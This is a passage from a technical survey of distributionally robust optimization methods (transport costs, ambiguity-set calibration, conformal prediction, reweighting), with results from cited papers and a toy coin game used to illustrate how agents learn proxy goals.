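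Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for small changes to handwritten digits that alter the correct answer but not a classifier's prediction. They took an image of a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and altered the first image toward the second. Forty people then labeled the results. Changing a few pixels, about 26 on average, gave the image a new label in 55% of cases. Changing any number of pixels by at most 0.3 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, did so in 21%.

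The classifiers with defenses handled these images worse than the one without. In the later study by Tramèr and colleagues, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 80% of the successful few-pixel changes, while those of five robust models matched on between 27% and 58%. Another model was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it defined the correct answer as the original label, even where people saw a different digit.

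The same study explains how a classifier can be too robust and still do well on ordinary test data. In the standard digit collection, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an image shows an 8, and small pixel changes barely affect that count, though the count is presumably a very weak clue among handwritten digits in general. The researchers then constructed a task in which the effect is exact. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, determines the correct label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, almost always has the same sign as the first in the training data, but elsewhere the signs match only about half the time. If the adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.99, it can reverse the sign of the first but not of the second. A model that uses only the second feature is therefore almost perfectly robust, unlike a model that uses the first.

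In this task the second feature acts as a proxy goal, and the model learns it because reversing it has a higher transport cost. Keeping the allowed changes small does not fully remove the danger. On the digits, even models trained against changes below 0.1 per pixel were more vulnerable to the altered images than an undefended model. These numbers come from classifiers of simple images and do not carry over to game-playing agents, but the cause is the label convention, which would also be present in imitation learning.

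### Learning a direction-dependent cost

If changed inputs must keep their original labels, the adversary should leave the coin where it is and change what the proxy goal relies on. For example, if the row of positions is extended to 12 while the coin stays at position 10, the recorded action at position 10, "stop", is still correct, but the agent that goes right continues past the coin. This separates the two goals just as well as moving the coin does. The transport cost should therefore treat coin moves as large and changes to the row as small, whereas with a simulator it is safe and useful to treat coin moves as small.

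A cost of this kind assigns different values to equally large changes in different features. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) learned one from the training labels in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method looks for a distance that puts nearby examples with the same label close together and keeps examples with different labels apart. Changes to features that predict the label then have a large transport cost, and changes to other features have a small one. The method can't distinguish a proxy from the intended goal when both predict the label perfectly. In the original coin data, the labels would provide no basis for assigning a larger cost to moving the coin than to moving the end of the row.

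Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, draw the missing information from several training environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions. They assume that each input feature is either stable or unstable. Stable features, such as the bird in a photograph of a waterbird, have the same relationship to the target in every environment. Unstable features, such as the water behind the bird, may relate to the target differently in different environments, and they add nothing to the prediction once the stable features are known.

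Their transport cost gives each feature i a weight wᵢ:

$$c_w(x,x')=\sum_i w_i^2\,(x_i-x_i')^2,$$

again with an infinite cost for changing the label. Every weight is at least 1, and the smallest is exactly 1. A high weight protects a feature, while a weight near 1 leaves it open to large changes. At the same radius, the resulting ball is smaller than the one with equal weights, because no move has become cheaper and some have become more expensive.

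Training alternates between the model and the weights. With the weights fixed, the model is updated by the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}L_e(\theta)+\alpha\max_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}}\big(L_e(\theta)-L_{e'}(\theta)\big),$$

where 𝓔 is the set of training environments, L_e is the model's average loss in environment e, and α sets the importance of equal performance. A model that relies on an unstable feature tends to do well in one environment and badly in another. The second term is then large, and the method can reduce it by making that feature cheaper to perturb relative to the others.

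A small regression problem shows the mechanism. The target depends on a stable feature S, and an unstable feature V depends on the target. V rises with the target in 180 training points and falls slightly with it in another 20. With ordinary training, the model relied heavily on V and failed when V's relationship to the target changed. With a ball whose cost weighted both features equally, the model became more uniform across test environments as the radius grew, because the coefficients of both features shrank. Its average error was much worse than with ordinary training. The learned cost gradually reduced the coefficient of V and left that of S nearly unchanged.

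The next table gives results from larger tests. Invariant risk minimization, a rival method, also uses several environments and looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them. The first three rows show prediction error on simulated data, so lower is better. The figures in the second and third rows come from the test environment where the unstable features were least informative.

| Test | Ordinary training | Equal-weight ball | Invariant risk minimization | Learned weights |
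|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased selection of examples, average error | 0.572 | 0.532 | 0.477 | 0.452 |
| Five stable and five unstable features, error | 0.824 | 1.165 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Nine stable features and one unstable, error | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.294 |
| Colored digits, accuracy | 0.085 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The equal-weight ball did worse than ordinary training in two of the three simulated tests, which is direct evidence that a transport ball can hurt performance when its cost treats every feature alike. Liu and colleagues attribute this to perturbed stable features, for which the correct new target is unavailable. The model therefore trains on altered inputs with outdated targets and learns to rely less on every feature.

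The colored digits are the closest of these tests to goal misgeneralization. The model had to predict a binary label from a digit's shape, but the digit's color was also a strong clue in training. The researchers reversed the relationship between color and label at test time. A model trained the ordinary way relied on color and scored far below chance. The learned weights raised accuracy to 0.57, against 0.50 for random guessing. The researchers had flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so if the test labels had the same noise, a model that used only shape, and used it perfectly, would have scored about 0.80. The model trained with the learned weights had mostly stopped relying on color but had not learned to use shape well.

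Learned weights also did worse than some alternatives where conditions changed little. In the test with five unstable features, error in the first training environment was 0.324 with learned weights and 0.281 with ordinary training. On house prices, where the environments were construction periods, the method was slightly worse than two of its rivals on the two oldest periods and better on later ones. The theory deals with individual input features. For the colored digits, the researchers first trained a network to turn each image into 128 features, then applied the weights to those.

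### Costs built from outside knowledge

Designers can also take the directions to protect from earlier models. The knowledge-guided method that Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 starts with a linear predictor θ trained on related data and adds a charge for changing its prediction:

$$c(x,x')=\|x-x'\|^2+\lambda\,\big(\theta^{\top}(x-x')\big)^2.$$

A larger λ expresses more confidence in the old predictor, and an infinite λ forbids any move that changes its output. For linear regression with infinite λ, training against the worst distribution in the ball is equivalent to minimizing

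$$\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}(\beta)}+\sqrt{r}\,\min_{\kappa}\|\beta-\kappa\theta\|,$$

where β is the new model's coefficients and κ is a free scaling factor. The robust model is thus pulled toward a multiple of the old one, and the pull grows with the radius. In simulations with small samples this predicted better than an ordinary transport ball. But if the old predictor had itself learned a proxy, a larger radius would pull the new model toward that proxy.

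*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2026) extends this to several directions, which together form a representation of the inputs. Each direction has its own λ, chosen by cross-validation, so the method can give little weight to a misleading direction. The paper also studies future populations that differ from the one that supplied the data. If their true coefficients differ only outside the representation, a stronger penalty makes the method's confidence region more likely to contain them. Full protection still helps when the representation is only estimated, provided the estimate is close enough to the true representation and shifts within the representation are small.

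In simulations of future populations with many candidate directions, average error was 25.7% lower than with an ordinary ball. In a test on bone marrow cells, the model predicted nine surface proteins from gene activity, using four other batches of cells as outside knowledge. For more than half of the proteins, the share of variation it explained was over 0.1 higher than with the ordinary ball. The theory and these experiments concern linear models. The confidence region also becomes wider in the unprotected directions, which accounts for some of the better coverage.

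For deep networks, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) measures distance between the network's features just before its final layer. Two photographs are close if the network represents them similarly, even if many pixels differ. The method allows small changes in these features within groups, such as waterbirds on land, that are defined by the label and a named misleading attribute. Someone therefore has to identify the attribute and label the training data with it.

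Measuring distance with internal features has a further limitation. If a network has stopped representing the coin, moving the coin has zero transport cost but also leaves the network's output unchanged. The adversary therefore can't raise the loss this way if the example keeps its original label. Recomputing the reward after the move would expose the failure immediately.

### Whether the right cost requires knowing the goal

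All these methods need some information about which features matter, and anyone who has it might be able to specify the intended goal directly. Tramèr and colleagues prove a strict version of this objection, that constructing a distance perfectly aligned with a task is as hard as solving the task. A distance is perfectly aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Given such a distance and one labeled example of each class, a program could classify any new input correctly by choosing the label of the nearest example.

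A transport cost can fall well short of that standard and still be useful. With a simulator, designers only need to know that coins might appear elsewhere and assign a low cost to moving them. They could assign the same low cost to moving enemies, walls and platforms without deciding which of these the goal concerns, because the reward program computes the correct reward in each new level. Designers need to know much more when changed inputs keep their original labels, because the cost must then be high for changing any feature that determines the correct answer.

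Data from several environments can supply part of this knowledge. In the regression example of Liu and colleagues, only a tenth of the points came from the environment where the misleading relationship was different. In the colored digits example, 500 of the 20,500 images did. The researchers labeled each example with its environment but didn't identify the misleading features. The method could therefore use unequal performance across environments as a warning sign, whereas ordinary training let the larger environment dominate.

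However, the environments have to differ in a way that separates the intended goal from its proxy. In the imitation version of the coin game, a few recorded walks toward coins in the middle of the row would show that the end of the row is an unreliable guide to where the coin is. If every environment has its coin at position 10 of a ten-position row, the agent that goes right has zero loss in all of them. The average loss and the gap between environments are then both zero, so they provide no signal for learning the weights. Environments that differed only in background color could reveal that color is unstable, but the coin would still always be at the end of the row.

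## Setting the size and shape of the ambiguity set

Calibrating an ambiguity set means choosing its radius, and sometimes its center and transport cost, so that it contains a particular distribution with a stated probability. A set meant to contain the training distribution only has to cover sampling error, while one meant to contain the deployment distribution also has to cover the shift between the two.

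*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the radius into two terms, r + η, where r covers sampling error and η covers distribution shift. A formula gives r from the number of examples. Users have to set η from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or try several values and see how cautious the results become.

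### How the radius shrinks with more data

The classical radius comes from a concentration bound, which limits the probability that a sample lies far from its source. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use one that Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin proved. For N independent examples with d dimensions each, where d is not 2 and extreme values are rare, the type-1 distance satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,W(P,\hat P)\ge r\,\big]\ \le\ c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,N\,r^{\max(d,2)}\big)\qquad\text{for } r\le 1.$$

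The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the tails of P fall off. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability β and solving for r gives the radius

$$r_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

provided N is large enough for the result to be at most 1. A ball of this radius contains P with probability at least 1 − β.

The radius depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm, so extra confidence requires little additional data. The dimension d matters far more, because halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data when d is above 2.

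| Dimensions of each example | Data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 8 times as much |
| 5 | 32 times as much |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much |
| 20 | about 1.05 million times as much |

A designer with 10,000 examples in ten dimensions would need about 10.2 million to halve the radius. This is because the sample resembles a spread-out distribution to within r only if most points have an example within about r of them, and the number of examples this takes grows like (1/r)^d in d dimensions.

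The formula is also hard to use at any sample size because c₁ and c₂ are rarely known. Long and colleagues observe that practitioners therefore usually choose the radius by validation or tune it as a hyperparameter.

### Why a smaller radius is often enough

If the ball contains P, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true loss for every loss function, including losses that no model under consideration could have. Designers usually need this bound only for the models they might select, and it can hold for those models even if P lies outside the ball.

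Rui Gao used this difference to prove guarantees that avoid the curse of dimensionality. For broad classes of losses, a radius that shrinks like 1/√N is enough, apart from smaller error terms, so halving the radius takes four times the data in any dimension. The complexity of the model class still affects the constants. According to Long and colleagues' summary, the radius balances the average training loss against how much the loss varies.

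Jose Blanchet and co-authors start from the model's parameters in a method called robust Wasserstein profile inference. Let θ* be the best parameters under the true distribution P. The method finds how far the data would have to move before θ* became optimal for them:

$$R_N(\theta^*)=\min_Q\big\{W_c(Q,\hat P):\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta^*,Z)]=0\big\}.$$

The gradient condition means that θ* is optimal under Q, at least for a convex loss. The researchers set the radius to a value that R_N(θ*) stays below with probability 1 − β, and they estimate that value from the large-sample behavior of R_N(θ*). When R_N(θ*) is below the radius, the ball contains some distribution that makes θ* optimal, but it may not contain P itself. With squared distance as the transport cost, R_N(θ*) shrinks like 1/N, which again corresponds to a distance of order 1/√N.

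Cross-validation needs even less theory. Designers set aside part of the data, train a model at each of several radii on the rest, and keep the radius whose model has the lowest loss on the part they set aside. This often works well, but the theorem's guarantee about P does not apply to a radius chosen this way.

All three approaches can give a radius of zero in the ten-position game. Gao's argument concerns the loss on training levels, where there is no sampling error to cover. In profile inference, "go right" is already optimal for the observed data, so the data distribution does not have to shift. In cross-validation, the held-out levels also have their coins at position 10, so the agent that goes right and the agent that gets the coin both score perfectly at every radius. Cross-validation could choose a useful radius only if designers held out a different kind of level, such as one with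 the coin in the middle.

### Correcting the ball with held-out errors

Instead of enlarging a badly placed ball, designers can move it. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for decisions that depend on a forecast, such as how much emergency capacity to buy before a power outage. A base model takes a context x, such as the weather and the state of the equipment, and predicts a whole distribution for one numerical outcome y. The method, diagnostic-transport DRO, leaves the base model unchanged and corrects it with data that the model did not train on:

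1. For each held-out pair, compute u = F(y | x), the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred.
2. Estimate G(u), the share of these values at or below each level u, for contexts like x. If the model is right, they spread evenly between 0 and 1 and G(u) = u.
3. Build the correction T(y) = F⁻¹(G⁻¹(F(y))), with every function taken at context x.
4. Apply T to every distribution in a ball around the model's forecast, and choose the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over the result.

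Suppose the true outcome exceeds the model's median 80% of the time. Then G(0.5) = 0.2, and the correction moves the model's 20th percentile up to its old median. This also moves the center of the ball. The transport cost between two outcomes becomes the distance between them before the correction, so it is lower where T stretches the scale and higher where T compresses it.

In one worked example, each unit of capacity costs 1 and each unit of shortage costs 20. The example compares an ordinary ball with one that uses a corrected transport cost, both centered at 0.8 with radius 0.015. With the ordinary ball, the best choice is to buy the maximum capacity, 1 unit, at a worst-case cost of 1. The correction lowers the best choice to 0.9 units and the worst-case cost to 0.96.

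The method's theorem assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded interval of length Δ, that the model's distribution and the correction are continuous and strictly increasing, and that the held-out pairs are independent draws from the target population. The corrected set then contains the true distribution for context x with probability at least 1 − α if the radius is

$$\varepsilon=\Delta\left[r_n(x,\alpha/2)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right].$$

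Here r_n bounds the error in estimating G from n held-out pairs, and m is the number of outcomes simulated from the base model. With α = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the second term adds about 4.7% of the outcome range. Both terms approach zero as n and m grow.

If no model in the base model's family can represent the true distribution, refitting converges to a distribution some fixed distance from it, and a valid ball around the refitted model needs at least that radius however much data arrive. In the coin game, the distance of 4.5 to a uniformly placed coin is likewise a lower bound on the radius.

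Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated problems with between 100 and 6,400 held-out pairs. In one, the typical outcome moved from about 0.42 in training to about 0.57 afterward, and refitting eventually did about as well as the correction. In the other three, the outcomes had distributions that the Gaussian base model could not represent, and the correction gave lower regret than refitting. The changed transport cost helped most when 8% of outcomes came from a separate group with high values. The method also did well on outage records from Indianapolis, where monthly decisions from 2017 to 2024 started from a model fitted to 2014–2016 data. These experiments chose the radius by validation, so they provide evidence that the correction is useful but do not test the radius formula.

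For a proxy goal, the important assumption is that the held-out pairs come from the target population. Suppose the model forecasts the coin's position, and in deployment coins can lie anywhere on the row. Held-out levels from deployment would reveal the change, and the correction would move the center toward a uniform distribution. The radius would then need to cover only the remaining estimation error. If the held-out levels come from the training process, they contain no distinguishing levels, so the correction does nothing and the coverage statement doesn't cover levels with displaced coins. Designers who have labeled deployment levels could also train on them directly. In the outage study, the correction relied on outcomes from previous months, so it could reflect a change only after outages had revealed it.

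A simpler way to change the shape is to limit how far the adversary can move mass from each region. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space of data points into regions and give the mass that starts in each region its own transport budget. The adversary can no longer use one region's budget to make an extreme change in another. In the dual problem, each region has its own penalty on movement in place of the single γ. Papagoudis and Boskos compute budgets that give the set a target coverage over a class of distributions that designers specify, and leave a finite-sample theorem to later work. In the coin game, all the mass starts at position 10, so a budget for coins that start in the middle has no effect. The calibration would account for displaced coins only if designers included distributions with displaced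 coins in the class.

### Conformal thresholds and the allowance for shift

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a threshold for future ones. Each calibration example gets a score that is higher when the model does worse on it. With 99 scores and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the next example comes from the same distribution, its score will be at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%.

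That probability is an average over calibration sets, and a particular set may give a threshold that is too low. Long and colleagues therefore ask for at least 1 − δ coverage with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of calibration set. Conformal prediction can achieve this by taking a somewhat higher score as its threshold. Their DRO method keeps the usual score and adds a radius to it. They use the type-∞ transport distance, which limits how far every bit of mass may move and not just the average. For K scores in a bounded interval, the radius is

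$$r_K(\beta)=\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2K}},$$

where m is now a lower limit on the density of the scores throughout the interval. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the radius is 0.043 with 1,000 scores but 1.36 with a single score, which is more than the whole range. The density limit is usually unknown. The conformal correction doesn't need it, which makes its guarantee easier to obtain when there is no shift.

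The researchers tested both approaches on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. Each of 1,000 runs used 1,000 images for calibration and 49,000 for testing. They aimed to produce sets of labels that contained the right one at least 90% of the time, for at least 90% of calibration sets.

| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% coverage | Average number of labels |
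|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 90.1% | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| Conformal prediction with exact correction | 91.2% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| DRO, radius 0.02 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 2.3 |
| DRO, radius 0.03 | 93.5% | 96.5% | 3.0 |

The last average omits the 6% of runs in which the larger radius pushed the threshold past the highest possible score, so the set contained all 1,000 labels. Including those runs raises the average to 63.1. The researchers picked both radii, so the formula's guarantee applies to neither.

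They then calibrated on clean images and tested on images with added noise, blur or fog. Under the strongest noise, the average coverage of standard conformal prediction fell to 50%. One model of this shift allows every score to rise by up to η and a share ρ of the examples to change by any amount. Under the mildest motion blur, the conformal version using this model met the stricter target in every run, with a median of 6.8 labels. It kept the guarantee at the two lowest of five severity levels and then deteriorated. The DRO version kept the guarantee at higher severity levels, but often by returning every label, as it did in 34% of runs under the mildest blur.

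The researchers used information from outside the calibration data to set the allowances, η and ρ. They chose values that would give another method 90% average coverage on mildly corrupted images, so they had already seen examples of the shift. In the coin game, the agent that goes right scores 0 on every calibration level, so the threshold before any allowance is also 0. When the coin is placed uniformly, the agent scores 1 in 90% of levels. Covering that change would take either η = 1, the full range of the loss, or ρ = 0.9, which is possible only if the permitted failure rate is above 90%. A designer could not tell from calibration scores without failures that either allowance needs to be so large.

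### Calibrating for a distribution that varies

Sometimes each new case has its own distribution. Two patients with identical medical records may respond differently to a drug because they have different subtypes of a disease, and the data contain only one outcome for each patient. Pooling the outcomes estimates an average distribution over patients, and a ball that shrinks around this average can exclude the next patient's distribution. *Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) builds an ambiguity set to cover the next case's distribution.

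Their construction starts with conformal regions, sets of outcomes that the next outcome should miss with probability at most γ. Let Q be the unknown distribution for the next case, and let 1 − Q(C_γ) be the probability it puts outside the region C_γ. Averaged over future cases, this is the probability that the next outcome misses the region, so it is at most γ. Dividing by γ gives a quantity with an average of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with that average exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The researchers combine several regions with weights w_k that add up to 1, and define the set as

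$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{Q:\ \sum_k\frac{w_k}{\gamma_k}\,\big(1-Q(C_{\gamma_k})\big)\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

With one region, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the set contains every distribution that puts at most 25% of its probability outside the region. More regions divide the outcomes into nested shells, and putting probability in a shell farther out uses more of the adversary's budget. Finding the worst case then means solving a small linear program for the probability in each shell. At least one optimal solution puts probability in no more than two shells.

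The set is guaranteed to contain the next case's distribution with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets, contexts and cases. This guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, so the next case must arise in the same way as the earlier ones. Designers must also choose the weights without using the final calibration data.

Zhang and Zhu tested the method on a problem of stocking two products when a hidden event affects demand. They gave the competing transport ball the exact average distribution, so estimation error could not explain its failures. The target coverage was 80%.

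| Method | Cases whose distribution the set contained | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Transport ball around the average | 34.5% | 0.853 |
| Conformal-DRO, one region | 92.7% | 1.616 |
| Conformal-DRO, eight regions | 94.5% | 1.319 |

The averages come from ten repetitions. Using eight regions reduced Conformal-DRO's regret by 18.4%, but its regret was still about 55% higher than the transport ball's.

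In the coin game, the method can discourage a proxy goal and still give a false sense of safety. Suppose all 100 calibration levels have their coins at position 10 and the score is the coin's distance from there. The region for γ = 0.05 then contains only position 10. With α = 0.2, the adversary may put up to 25% of the coins anywhere else on the row. As with a flat transport cost, the agent that goes right and one that fails only at position 1 have the same worst-case loss, here 0.25. Only an agent that gets the coin everywhere does better.

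But a uniformly placed coin is away from position 10 in 90% of levels, so this deployment distribution lies outside the set. The agent that goes right would have a loss of 0.9, well above the certified limit of 0.25. The theorem remains valid because it covers only deployment levels that are exchangeable with the calibration levels, and these are not. Setting γ = 0.18 would include the uniform distribution, but the calibration data give no reason to choose that value.

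### Using deployment inputs without their labels

Designers may see the inputs an agent will face before they know the right outputs. In *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2024) study the case where a single new input x is known but its outcome is not. They assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. They use past data to estimate the outcome distribution at x in two ways. A kernel estimate gives more weight to past examples close to x, while a parametric estimate fits a rule such as a linear regression and extends it to x.

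The ambiguity set contains only distributions close to both estimates, Q̂₁ and Q̂₂:

$$\mathcal{U}(x)=\{Q:\ W(Q,\hat Q_1)\le\varepsilon_1\ \text{ and }\ W(Q,\hat Q_2)\le\varepsilon_2\}.$$

This intersection of two balls is nonempty exactly when the distance between the estimates is at most ε₁ + ε₂. If both balls contain the true distribution, so does their intersection, which also excludes some implausible distributions that either ball alone would include. For a loss that is piecewise linear in the outcome, the worst-case problem becomes a linear program.

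The two estimates have different weaknesses. In one example, past inputs lie between 0 and 1 and new ones between 1 and 1.4. The kernel estimate becomes erratic because it has few examples nearby. The linear estimate remains steady but misses a curve in the true relationship. For one-dimensional outcomes and no shift, Wang and colleagues prove that the kernel estimate is within t + c₀Lh^b of the truth, except with probability at most

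$$c_1\exp(-c_2\,n\,h^{d}\,t^2).$$

Here h is the width of the neighborhood around x, d is the dimension of the inputs, and L and b describe how smoothly the typical outcome changes with the input. Roughly nh^d examples fall near x. In ten dimensions with h = 0.1, that is one ten-billionth of n, so the curse of dimensionality returns because of the input dimension. The theorem also assumes that the training data cover the whole input region. This assumption fails if no training screen shows a displaced coin.

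In the imitation version of the coin game, a new screen might have both the agent and the coin at position 5, so the correct action is "stop". The most similar training screen may have the agent at position 5 and the coin at position 10, where the expert went right. A fitted rule based on the agent's position also gives "go right", while one based on the gap between agent and coin gives "stop". Both rules fit the recordings perfectly. If the estimates from the most similar screen and the fitted rule agree on "go right", small balls around them exclude the correct action. If they disagree, the distance between them forces larger radii and shows designers that the recordings don't determine the correct action. Designers would need a label for the new screen to resolve this ambiguity.

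Designers could also measure the shift using a larger collection of unlabeled levels. With 100 uniformly placed coins, the estimated transport distance would be about 4.5 (standard error 0.29). In a simulator, designers could then choose a large enough radius or train on those levels directly. In imitation learning, an expert would still have to label the new screens.

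## Reweighting training data instead of moving it

A reweighting set only allows changes to how often the training examples occur. An adversary limited to such a set can make a rare game level common but can't add a new one. Each example keeps its original input and label, so reweighting avoids the outdated labels that a transport ball can create in imitation learning, but it protects only against situations already in the data.

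### Weights, subpopulations and named groups

Give each example z a weight w(z), which is its probability under the new distribution Q divided by its probability under the training distribution P. The weights can't be negative, and they must average 1. An f-divergence measures how uneven they are:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\,[f(w(Z))],\qquad w(z)=\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)},$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. An f-divergence ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most familiar case.

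No finite weight can give probability to an example that has none under the training distribution P. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) illustrates this with two distributions of patients' ages that differ only at 55 and 60. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite because one includes an age that the other lacks. The transport distance is finite because 55 and 60 are five years apart.

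A simpler reweighting set caps every weight at 1/α. As Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain, the worst-case loss is then the average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up a share α of the data. It equals

$$R_\alpha(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\big[(\ell(\theta,Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

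where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Only losses above the threshold η contribute to the average, so training concentrates on the hardest examples.

Suppose 1% of the training levels in the ten-position game have a moved coin, and α = 0.1, so weights can rise tenfold. The agent that goes right fails only on those levels. The adversary can raise their share to 10%, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.10, compared with an average loss of 0.01. Training to within 0.05 of the optimum could therefore still produce this agent under the average loss, but not under the worst-case loss. If no training level has a moved coin, the agent's loss is 0 on every level, so reweighting gives a worst-case loss of 0 at any radius, whereas a transport ball of radius 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 0.5.

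Reweighting also cannot broaden a narrow set of distinguishing levels. If the 1% of moved coins are all at position 9, an agent that gets the coin only at positions 9 and 10 has a worst-case loss of 0 under reweighting, but it would fail on 80% of levels with a uniformly placed coin. A transport ball of radius 0.5 around the same data gives this agent a worst-case loss of 0.255, because the adversary can move coins to position 8.

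Designers can also divide the data into named groups and let only the groups' shares vary. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss. If one group contains the levels with moved coins, the agent that goes right has a worst-case loss of 1, even if there is only one such level.

### When free reweighting changes nothing

In classification, distributionally robust training over an f-divergence ball can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove this most directly for the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

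Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share p of the data. The adversary wants to raise the weight of the errors, and since they all have the same loss, the cheapest way is to give them equal weights. It can therefore raise the error share to the largest q that satisfies

$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)\le r.$$

The worst-case loss depends on how many examples the classifier gets wrong, not which ones. As long as this loss is below 1, a classifier with fewer training errors also has a lower worst-case loss, so the ordinary and worst-case objectives rank classifiers in the same order.

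The next table applies this to two imperfect agents in the game where 1% of the coins are moved. One agent goes right, and the other gets every moved coin but fails some levels with the coin at position 10 because it is clumsy.

| Agent | Average loss | Worst case, weights up to 10 | Worst case, named groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right, fails on all moved coins | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Gets moved coins, fails on 2% of all levels | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

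Free reweighting, like ordinary training, ranks the agent with the proxy goal above the other agent. Naming the groups reverses that ranking. An agent that gets every coin would have zero loss under all three objectives, so the choice of objective matters most when training can't produce such an agent.

Hu and colleagues extend the result, under stronger conditions, to the smoother substitutes for the zero-one loss that classifiers train on in practice, such as cross-entropy. At least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution if f is differentiable, the loss belongs to a broad class of standard classification losses, the model can represent any function and the true training distribution is known. The result is weaker with finite data and a limited model. For a binary classifier, any point that robust training can converge to is then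 also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily and may produce a different classifier from the original loss.

The researchers trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately, and propose tying the weights within groups. They tested linear models on eight datasets, measuring the worst error rate when class proportions could shift. Free weights did worse than ordinary training on five datasets, while tied weights did better on seven. On a dataset of printed letters, the worst-case error was 36.6% with ordinary training, 34.7% with free weights and 22.5% with tied weights. Tied weights raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

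### DRO as a search for weights

If worst-case training only changes the weights of existing data, designers might get the same model by choosing good weights in advance. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show how far this is true. Take a finite set of distributions P₁, …, P_K, and let C_k(θ) be the model's average loss on P_k, which must be differentiable. At any local minimum θ* of the worst-case loss, there are nonnegative mixture weights λ_k, adding up to 1, such that

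$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\nabla C_k(\theta^*)=0.$$

The robust solution is therefore a stationary point of the average loss on that mixture. If no mixture satisfied the equation, some small change in θ would reduce the loss on all K distributions, and θ* wouldn't be a minimum.

When the losses are convex in θ, a stationary point is a global minimum, so ordinary training on the right mixture gives the robust solution. This can fail for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two losses, roughly tanh(1 + θ) and tanh(1 − θ). The larger of the two losses is smallest at θ = 0, but their equal mixture has a local maximum there, so ordinary training would move away from it. The researchers expect such cases to be rare in very large networks but say this needs more evidence.

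Even where the two are equivalent, designers can't easily choose the weights in advance, because the right λ_k depend on the solution.

Conversely, a local minimum of the average loss on any mixture is also a local minimum of max_k {C_k(θ) − r_k}, for suitable constants r_k. Choosing these constants amounts to deciding how much loss is acceptable on each distribution. In an example from *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), one group's photographs come from bad cameras, so its loss stays high whatever the model does. Without the constants, worst-case training can accept large losses on every other group for small gains on that one. Setting r_k to the lowest loss achievable on P_k alone prevents this and turns the objective into worst-case regret.

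### Group DRO and the Waterbirds experiment

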